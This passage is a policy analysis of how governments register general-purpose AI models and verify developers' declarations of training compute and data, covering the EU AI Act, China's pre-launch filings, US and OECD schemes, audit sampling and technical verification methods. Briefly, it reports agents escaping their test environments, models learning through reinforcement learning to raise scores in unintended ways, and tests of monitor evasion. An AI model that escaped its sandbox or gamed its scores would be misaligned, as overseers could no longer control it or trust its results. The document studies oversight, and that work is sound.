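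In August the AI Accountability Lab also found it hard to tell which models a summary covered. Google used one document for a broad family of models, even where it had trained them differently. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and outsiders could not tell whether Sol was similar enough to share Luna's. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, but did not name the version, and none listed the websites they had crawled themselves. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a given method to filter illegal content, so a reader could not tell whether it had.

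Errors in these declarations are unlikely to be corrected soon. The AI Office can check that a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the provider trained on specific works, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these duties. That date is from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. An article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings, gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety,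 transparency measures* (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. She published it that weekend, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), and 29 August was a Saturday.

Some requests concerned how developers of the most advanced models protect them from theft, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release. Others concerned copyright and training data. Virkkunen told Euractiv that these went to companies that had not published the training-data form or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright. Some recipients may therefore have already published the form.

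Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests. According to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, the Commission's spokesman gave the same figure for requests on both subjects combined and would not name the companies.

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state what information the Commission wants and by when, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, and one with a turnover of €50 million up to €15 million, which is 30 per cent of its turnover.

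If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it fails to answer the second, according to Euractiv. The Commission can also evaluate the model, demand changes or, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

The Commission has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, about one for each company that received a request (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The same unit also has to evaluate the most advanced models.

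The Portuguese news site ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. By 9 November the companies had answered the first safety questions, and the AI Office was analysing the replies. Virkkunen said both companies had filed the incident reports the act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

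Several European organisations point out in an open letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), that the act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. They were writing about the most advanced models, for which the Commission already receives notifications and reports. It would need to start receiving declarations about smaller models before it could verify them.

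### China's filing before launch

China's rules do not depend on compute, so a chatbot built on a small model needs the same filing as one built on a very large model. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a criterion officials interpret broadly, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

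The provider applies to the regulator's provincial office, which reviews the file and passes it to the national office. The file contains a security self-assessment, the terms of service, the instructions for the people who labelled the training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials also question the model themselves.

TC260-003, a technical standard issued in February 2024, sets out what the self-assessment must show, and a national standard has since built on it. Under the 2024 text, the provider must inspect at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. The provider must also put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of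 those it should answer.

These tests mainly cover the content of the model's output. The standard's 31 listed risks include threats to state power, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights. Under the standard, providers should also pay attention to the risk that people will use models to write malicious software or make biological weapons. It sets no pass mark for either, so a model could pass every test and still be very good at finding software flaws.

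The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, such as research institutes and companies with internal tools. A developer that posts weights for download without running a public service also appears to fall outside the measures, although a company that later builds a service on those weights may have to file. An app that only calls a model already on file needs a simpler registration with the provincial office instead of a filing.

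The Cyberspace Administration reported that providers had completed 302 filings by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. There were also 159 of the simpler registrations by the end of March. The totals have since risen. They count services, so they do not show how many separate models China has on file.

### Federal reports and state laws in the United States

Executive Order 14110 defined a dual-use foundation model partly by its abilities, such as making it much easier for non-experts to design biological weapons or automating the discovery of software flaws. But it based reporting on compute thresholds until the Department of Commerce could write a better technical definition. Companies above the thresholds had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of model weights and their safety test results. The order required these reports under the Defense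 Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, which it expected to cover no more than about 15 companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. Because the scheme was short-lived and its reports were confidential, it provides little evidence about how well companies would have complied over time, and none about most smaller developers.

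Executive Order 14409 later set up a voluntary review. The order reportedly exempts open-weight models, which would exclude many smaller models.

The main state laws also exclude smaller models. Under California's SB 53, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from these large developers. New York's law uses the same thresholds.

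Another California law, AB 2013, has no compute threshold, so it does reach smaller developers. It requires developers to publish high-level summaries of the datasets behind their generative AI systems, as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes. As with the EU's summary, developers post these publicly rather than filing them with an agency, so an official who wanted a list of models would have to search for the summaries one by one.

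### The OECD's voluntary framework

The Hiroshima Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a questionnaire in which developers can report how they follow the code. The questions cover subjects such as identifying risks, security, transparency and handling incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

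Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and several Japanese firms, promised to take part when the OECD's reporting framework was launched. In September 2025, the OECD analysed the first 20 reports. The framework's questions are about how an organisation manages risk in general, so a company can answer all of them without listing its models. The OECD does not verify the answers, and a company that does not take part faces no penalty.

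Voluntary documentation is also patchy on Hugging Face. An analysis cited by Blankvoort and colleagues found that only 44.2 per cent of models there had a model card, the standard page describing a model. The cards varied widely in structure and content.

### What has made developers file

| System | Who must file | What the authority receives | Who checks | If a developer stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
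| EU AI Act, general-purpose models without systemic risk | No routine filing for signatories of the code; most providers keep documentation and all publish a training summary | Documentation, if it asks | AI Office, when it chooses | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| China's Interim Measures | Providers of most public generative AI services | A full file before launch | Provincial and national officials | Officials can suspend the service |
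| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Developers above the compute thresholds | Reports on training, security and tests | Department of Commerce | No duty since January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Nobody | Whatever volunteers submit | Federal reviewers | Nothing |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Incident reports; risk summaries from large developers | No routine check | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
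| OECD framework | Nobody | A public questionnaire | Nobody | Nothing |

The EU's experience suggests that enforcement greatly affects whether developers comply. Researchers found five training summaries in January 2026, five months after the duty to publish them took effect. They found 39 in the week after the Commission gained the power to fine, and 80 later. Part of the increase must come from new models and better searching. But OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries as of March, and all three are on the later list, although their legal duty had not changed in between.

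Companies in China submit filings because they need one to launch a public service. The requirement works for small models as well as large ones because officials can easily find a public chatbot and stop its operator. A set of weights on a foreign download site may have no operator in the country. To use China's method for open-weight models, an authority would need the power to withhold some other form of access, such as a listing on the main download sites.

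Neither system gives an authority a list of dual-use models. China's regulator has a register of services, and its files are mostly about content. The AI Office can demand detailed documentation on a model, but for most models below 10^25 FLOP it first has to find out that the model exists. The smallest useful addition to the EU's rules would be a short notice to the AI Office for every new general-purpose model, naming the model and its provider. Open-source developers would have to send one too, since the current exemption lifts the documentation requirement for many of the models that are hardest to withdraw.

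## Writing the declaration and checking its compute figure

From such a notice, the AI Office would learn that a model exists, but not how the provider made it or what it can do. A full declaration would cover both, and the authority has to decide which details to ask for. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists what a model registry should store and how anyone could verify the entries as open questions. The answers depend on each other, because an entry is hard to verify unless some other record could contradict it.

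### What to put on the form

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register of the most advanced models. Each entry would give the developer's identity, the model's size and general architecture, the compute and data used in training, the hardware, the results of any tests, and whether the model is open-source. Developers would file before releasing a model, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The register is meant to consist mainly of information that developers already have, and it would impose no licence or mandatory standard. Providers in the EU already have to keep much of this information in the technical documentation that the European Commission can request.

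A register of smaller models needs two items not on that list. One is the parent model, because small developers often start from someone else's weights or train on another model's outputs. The other is a hash of the weights, a short code computed from the file that changes completely if any part of the file changes. With the hash, a verifier can confirm that the file it receives for testing is the one the developer declared, but it cannot recognise an altered copy or learn how the developer trained the model.

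| Item | What the declarant enters | What a verifier can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Declarant | Legal name, responsible person, address | Company register |
| Parent models | Any model that supplied starting weights or training outputs | The parent's own entry, licences, payments for access |
| Data | Sources, number of tokens, number of passes, share written by models | Data files, access records for restricted data |
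| Training compute | Total, method of estimate, assumptions | Weights, training logs, invoices |
| Hardware and dates | Chip type and number, location, start and end | Cloud contracts, job records |
| Tests | Which tests, settings and scores, including bad results | The verifier's own tests |
| Release | Internal, paid access or open weights, with date | Download sites, the company's website |
| Weights | Hash of each released file | The file itself |

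US laboratories that handle listed pathogens and toxins already have to declare which ones they hold, who has access and how they keep them secure. Officials verify these declarations through inspections and check the backgrounds of key staff. McKernon and colleagues would enforce an AI register mainly by requiring businesses to use only registered models, and secondarily through fines based on turnover. They also recommend keeping entries confidential where practical, which matters for small companies whose choice of data may be their main trade secret.

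### Two ways to estimate training compute

The compute figure is the entry most likely to decide which duties a developer has. In an annex to its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission sets out two standard ways to estimate it. One works from the model's design. For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its weights for every token, it is the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token:

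C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

A token counts toward D each time the model processes it during training. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters made 164 passes over a dataset of 61 billion tokens, so it processed about 10 trillion tokens and used about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer who entered the size of the dataset as D would get 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is more than a hundred times too low. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so entering the total parameter count as N gives too high a figure. The authority should therefore ask for both the total number of parameters and the number active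 for each token.

The other estimate is based on the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their average utilisation (the share of that peak they achieved). In another of the Commission's examples, a developer used Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips for 370,000 chip-hours. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, the total was 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30 per cent, the same hours would give about 4 × 10^23.

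The design-based figure is usually easier to check. A verifier who has the weights can count the parameters, which leaves the token count as the main uncertainty. The hardware-based figure depends on utilisation, which varies with the team's skill, the software and the network between the chips.

The Commission lets providers use any method, provided that they document their assumptions and that, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. The margin is meant for cases such as an estimate made before training ends. A provider that reports 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP in good faith could have used as much as 1.25 × 10^23, and any reported figure above about 7.7 × 10^22 could belong to a model over the EU's lower threshold. An authority could reduce the problem by asking for a second figure after training, when the developer knows how many tokens it used.

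### Checking a filing against the invoices

Suppose a company declares an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 4 per cent below the EU's lower threshold. On H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, the run would take about 67,000 chip-hours, or 11 days on 256 chips.

The verifier asks for the cloud invoices and finds that the company paid for 150,000 chip-hours. If the company used them all on this model at the same utilisation, training took about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the threshold. The model would have processed about 4.5 trillion tokens, not 2 trillion.

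Poor utilisation could explain the whole gap. At 18 per cent, 150,000 hours would be just enough to train on 2 trillion tokens. The training log, which the software writes as it runs, should show whether each chip got through about 3,700 tokens a second, as it would at 18 per cent utilisation, or about 8,200, as it would at 40 per cent. If the company trained in 8-bit arithmetic, the invoices could cover even more compute than the verifier calculated, because the 989 TFLOP/s figure is for 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 can do roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second, and the Commission counts both types equally.

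If the log confirms 40 per cent, the company has to account for the other 83,000 hours. Its records might break down like this (the figures are invented):

| Use of the chips | Hours | Supporting record | In the compute figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 67,000 | Training log, saved copies of the weights | Yes |
| Failed run, abandoned | 22,000 | Log showing the error rising, then a fresh start | No |
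| Small experiments | 25,000 | Job records and configuration files | No |
| Tests and customer use | 12,000 | Test results, usage records | No |
| Reserved but idle | 9,000 | Cloud company's activity data | No |
| No record | 15,000 | None | Unknown |

The failed run stays out of the total only if the company discarded its weights. If the company resumed training from a copy saved before the failure, the steps up to that copy count. At 40 per cent utilisation, the 15,000 hours without a record could have supplied another 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which would bring the total to about 1.17 × 10^23.

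In this example, about 2,800 extra hours, less than 2 per cent of the invoice, would cross the threshold. Few companies keep records that precise. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a logging system for the largest AI companies, designed to verify a slowdown in frontier research. Companies would log the chip-hours, chip type, time, owner, code and data for each research job, estimate how much of their hardware was idle, and have an outside auditor check the result. Dean and Larsen think the basic version could be cheated, and that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. On 150,000 hours, a 6 per cent error is 9,000 hours, more than three times the amount needed to cross the threshold here.

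Invoices can therefore expose large understatements but often can't settle close cases. For those, the verifier should focus on the token count, using the data files and the training log. Some companies can sort their compute by purpose, at least roughly. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo de la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic did so for one week of its research and development in July 2026 and found that 6 per cent went to safety work. A start-up may have only the records its job-scheduling software saved by default, so an authority should specify in advance which logs to keep and for how long.

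Invoices that match the declared compute are weaker evidence than invoices that don't, because the company may also have used a second cloud account, its own chips or a partner's. Dean and Larsen list outside compute as one way to cheat their system. A company could also forge its logs, and the verifier would then need technical proof of the training run itself.

### What an accurate figure leaves out

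Even a correct compute figure can be a poor guide to how the model acquired its abilities. For its 10^25 FLOP threshold, the European Commission counts cumulative compute, including compute used to generate private synthetic data, while for its 10^23 FLOP threshold it counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's weights.

Suppose 200 billion of the example model's 2 trillion training tokens came from a model with 400 billion parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating these tokens took 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^11), or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. This is more than the company used for the entire training run, yet none of it counts towards the lower threshold. At the upper threshold, the company would have to include this compute, along with the compute for any samples it generated and discarded. It could leave the compute out if the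 synthetic data were publicly accessible, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public text.

The Commission also excludes the compute used to train the parent model in distillation. Including it would add the same operations to the total of every model that learned from that parent, but leaving it out hides much of what the new model gained. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Distillation explains only part of that difference. Published ideas, borrowed training material and theft also contribute, and none of these would appear in a FLOP count. On the form, a declarant should name every model whose outputs it trained on and give the number of tokens from each.

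Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to count consistently. During this stage, a model typically writes many answers, and the developer uses scores for those answers to adjust the model's weights. The Commission's annex does not mention reinforcement learning by name, though it excludes the compute for training a separate model to score the answers. At the lower threshold, one developer might count writing the answers as part of the update, while another might count only adjusting the weights. The authority can avoid this inconsistency by asking for separate figures for pre-training, answer generation and later updates.

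The figure excludes compute used to run the model after training. A declared test score therefore means little unless the developer also states how much reasoning it allowed the model. These omissions now matter more. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more emphasis on reinforcement learning.

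### Anthropic's figures and the argument over loss

Developers of leading models usually keep their training compute secret, but in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, stated that most of the company's 2026 Claude models stayed below 10^26 FLOP. He added that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. In an earlier note posted by Willison (2025), a writer reported hearing from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

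According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that the new figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply by Vladimir Nesov, who publishes his own compute estimates, shows how an outsider's estimate can go wrong. He had guessed that some of Anthropic's Opus models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. He now leans towards 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10^25 FLOP by the standard formula. He also thinks he may have assumed the wrong arithmetic precision and too high a utilisation. An authority that compared filings with estimates like these could easily accuse an honest developer of misreporting.

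Anthropic has also recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, according to its co-founder Sam McCandlish in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He said the company had regarded 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes the company trains models more efficiently.

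Kaplan was replying to *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should compare their models by a different quantity, perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower values of both are better. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each limit only once they are better able to understand and monitor their models.

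GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a test set from OpenAI's internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Pachocki wrote that a model at about 0.76 had begun to solve open mathematics problems, and that he expected further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

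Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but thinks it is inadequate as a limit. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and IT之家 both give the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
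| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.9 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while barely changing its loss, so Kaplan treats loss as giving only a lower bound on capability. He also warned that developers could game a loss limit, or respond to it by relying more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to raise its scores in ways its developers did not intend.

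Pachocki had conceded several of these points, including that developers use different test data and that step-by-step reasoning improves abilities without lowering perplexity. Loss does have an advantage over compute, because it falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to pre-train a model. A staff member at METR, an independent evaluator, made this argument in a personal capacity, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Kaplan would prefer a combination of a capability index measured after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and outside auditors based at the companies.

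For smaller models, loss could be a supplementary check. A verifier with the weights could measure it on its own secret text, which would avoid differences between developers' test sets. If a model with a declared 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP predicted that text as well as typical models with five times the compute, the verifier would have reason to ask questions. The result would not prove the filing false, because distillation or better data could explain it, and later training can change how well a model predicts ordinary text. The check would also miss most of what a developer added through reinforcement learning, so test results belong on the form beside the compute figure.

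### Choosing which filings to audit

If comparing invoices, logs and data files took two people two weeks per audit, 60 audits would take 240 person-weeks, or about a year's work for five full-time staff. An authority with several hundred filings could examine only some of them closely.

A random sample works well when false filings are common. If a fraction f of the filings is false and an audit always detects a false one, the chance that n random audits find at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 5 per cent of filings are false, 60 audits have a 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent, chance of finding at least one. If an audit detects a false filing only half the time, the chance falls to about 78 per cent.

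Rare falsehoods are much harder to find this way. If one of 1,000 filings is false, 60 random audits have only about a 6 per cent chance of including it. The authority would have to audit 950 filings for a 95 per cent chance. That one false filing could still be the most important on the register, for instance if the developer concealed that it had trained an open-weight biology model on restricted pathogen data.

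The authority should direct most of its audits at declarations that are more likely to be false or would do more harm if they were. Suspicious signs include a compute figure just under a threshold, a large gap between invoices and declared compute, an empty entry for parent models, and test scores that seem too high for the declared training. The potential harm depends on the model's abilities and on whether the developer can withdraw it after release.

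Suppose 50 of the 1,000 filings meet these criteria. The authority audits 40 of them and picks another 20 filings at random from the remaining 950. If the one false filing is among the 50, the chance of auditing it is 80 per cent. If it is elsewhere, the chance is about 2 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if all 60 audits were chosen at random. If the authority thinks its criteria have only a 50 per cent chance of capturing the false filing, the overall chance of auditing it is still 41 per cent.

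Dean and Larsen suggest another kind of weighting for large companies. Each company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it says do not advance AI capabilities, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they use. That makes sense when the aim is to account for compute, but in a register of smaller models it would direct auditors to the largest language models and away from small biological tools, some of which could be more dangerous.

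The 20 random audits are still necessary. Developers will learn or guess the criteria, and some will adjust their filings to avoid meeting them, for example by declaring 7 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 9.6 × 10^22. With random audits, no developer can be sure of escaping inspection. The audits also let the authority estimate how common errors are among filings that looked safe, and change its criteria if the estimate is too high.

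## Verifying how a model was trained

A verifier who suspects that a developer has forged its training logs needs evidence that would be hard to produce without doing the declared training. Researchers have proposed using copies of the model saved during training, statistical traces of the training data, signed reports from secure chips, cryptographic proofs, and measurements of a data centre's network traffic or power use. They designed many of these methods for the largest models, and some work much better than others on small ones.

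### Saved checkpoints and recomputation

Developers routinely save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training so that they can resume after a crash. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, which uses checkpoints as evidence in disputes over who owns a model. The developer hands over its checkpoints and the data it used between them. The verifier then repeats some stretches of the training to see whether they produce the same weights.

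Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea to regulation. Firmware on data-centre chips would save a hash of the weights in memory at random moments. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, and the developer would have to produce a training record that accounts for every hash on them. A developer could hide a run only if the inspectors missed every chip involved.

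A simpler version needs no new firmware. In *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientific work, the developer divides the run into segments of a fixed number of training steps. For each segment, it saves the starting checkpoint, a list of the data batches and the final weights, and it regularly publishes a hash that covers all of these records. A random draw selects the segments to check only after the hash is published, so the developer cannot prepare them specially. The developer keeps the selected segments and deletes the rest, which limits storage. The verifier restores each starting checkpoint, repeats the training steps and compares the results.

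The results rarely match exactly, because chips round numbers and order their additions differently. Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example of a calculation that comes to 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore measure the gap between the two sets of final weights relative to how far the weights moved:

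error = (distance between the declared and repeated end points) ÷ (average distance the two runs moved from the start)

If both runs moved 10 units and finished 0.1 units apart, the error is 1 per cent. If they moved 10 units in unrelated (perpendicular) directions, the error is about 141 per cent. The verifier must choose a cut-off that allows for rounding differences but leaves little room for cheating.

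Developers can avoid most of this difficulty by using settings that make training exactly repeatable. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that these settings added 1.6 to 8.2 per cent to the cost of training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips. Reinforcement learning also requires the verifier to reproduce the model's own answers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that many Nvidia systems can reproduce a model's outputs exactly without running more slowly, provided the operator records details such as the chip type, the exact weights and how it divided the work between chips.

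Repeating a sample of segments takes far less computation than repeating the whole run. Checking 6 per cent of the segments in the earlier 8-billion-parameter example would take about 4,000 chip-hours instead of 67,000. Such a sample would probably reveal widespread faking but miss a single false segment, such as one in which the developer used restricted pathogen data.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduce this gap with software that records a compact summary of the weights at each update and repeats about 1 per cent of the updates while training continues. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it detected almost every substitution, addition or removal of training data large enough to affect the model meaningfully. On the 2-billion-parameter model, training took at most 19 per cent longer and used at most 11 per cent more memory. However, the verifier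 has to trust a sealed program running on the developer's machine, and Liu and Sharma assume without proof that the developer cannot forge that program's behaviour.

### Tests for the declared data

Choi and colleagues also found a way to check whether a developer used the data it declared that takes less compute. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. The verifier measures how well successive checkpoints predict passages from each declared segment of the training data, compared with text the model never saw. If the declaration is true, the advantage should peak at the checkpoint immediately after the segment.

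The test can also give an upper limit on how much of the declared data the developer skipped. The verifier measures how much the model's prediction of unseen passages improved during the segment, and sets a cutoff that 10 per cent of them fall below. If only 2 per cent of the declared passages fall below that cutoff, the developer skipped at most about 2 ÷ 10, or 20 per cent, of the segment.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated the effect on GPT-2 and on Pythia models with 70 million and 1 billion parameters. Their checks used as little as 1.3 per cent of the original training compute. To make a false training history harder to invent, the developer also has to fix the initial weights and the order of the data in a way the verifier can check. They describe the methods as a toolkit without a proof of security, and say that a verifier may still need to repeat suspicious segments of the training.

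The test's main weakness for an authority concerned with dual use is that it detects missing data much better than extra data. A developer could train on everything it declared and add a small set of dangerous material. Liu and Sharma compared their system with this kind of statistical test and found that the test could not reliably detect additions. Recomputation can, because extra data in a segment changes the final weights.

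Both methods require the developer to show the verifier its data, code and checkpoints. To protect trade secrets, Shavit suggested running the checks on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, though somebody would have to build and secure it.

### Attestation by secure chips

Attestation could let a developer keep more of this material private. Some chips contain a secret key that the manufacturer installed and the owner cannot read. The developer loads its software into a protected area of the chip called a trusted execution environment. The chip computes a hash of the software and signs the hash with the key, and the verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records.

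A successful check shows that the chip is genuine and identifies the code it ran. Nvidia's H100 already has the basic features needed for this check. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, describes how data-centre operators can use them to prove this to third parties. If the verifier has also approved the training program, and that program records hashes of the data and counts the operations, a signed record could support most of a declaration, but it would not show who wrote the data.

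Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that attestation on AI chips needs more research before governments can rely on it. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around similar protections on older processors, and an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip has more opportunities to do so than a remote hacker. Citing earlier work, Ansari also reports that the protected area covered only one graphics chip at a time, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would remove this limit. A small developer could work within the limit by training on a single chip, but the 8-billion-parameter example used 256.

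Attestation also has to be in place before training starts, because a chip cannot later sign a report on a run that was done with the feature switched off.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer first publishes a commitment, which binds it to specific weights or data without disclosing them. It then computes a proof that a particular calculation on those weights or data gave a particular result. The verifier can check the proof in a fraction of a second without trusting the developer or a chip manufacturer.

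The difficulty is the time it takes to produce the proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, an early system, took about 15 minutes per training step on a small image-recognition network. Training a language model on 2 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million takes 500,000 steps. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take 14 years, and each of these steps involves far more work than a step of the small network.

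Proofs of fine-tuning are much closer to practical use, because a common method called LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving a step took about 17 seconds with a smaller set of added weights and 31 seconds with a larger one, so proving 10,000 steps would take between two and four days. A laptop could check the final proof in 0.18 seconds. The largest demonstration that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list used a 13-billion-parameter model and took about 250 seconds to prove a single step. Proving 10,000 steps would take about a month on the same equipment.

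In the method of Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. This could let a verifier check the model's pretraining loss without seeing the weights. Proofs of the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But the proof covers the finished model and not its training, so it would be equally valid if the developer had lied about the data, compute or parent model.

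Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to extend proofs to the full pre-training of frontier models. In their design, the developer commits to intermediate results during training, devices on the network record the traffic between machines, and an auditor asks for proofs of randomly selected steps. They estimate that this would raise the developer's costs by 2 to 10 per cent for a 405-billion-parameter model. They have not built the system and estimate that a proof of concept is about 36 months away. The design has 13 open problems and does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token.

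### Network traffic and power

A verifier can also monitor a data centre from outside its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing network taps on every wire between a cluster and the outside world. The taps store hashes of the traffic, and the operator keeps the original data. An auditor can later demand the data behind any hash and send it to a secure facility for checking. An operator that ran undeclared work would have to explain traffic that its declared work could not have produced.

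Power measurements reveal less about what the chips are doing but are easier to collect. According to the engineering review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), large training runs keep chips near full power for days or months, with sudden drops when many chips pause together, whereas power use fluctuates more randomly when a model is answering users. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests methods for detecting training from a whole data centre's power use, but only on simulated data.

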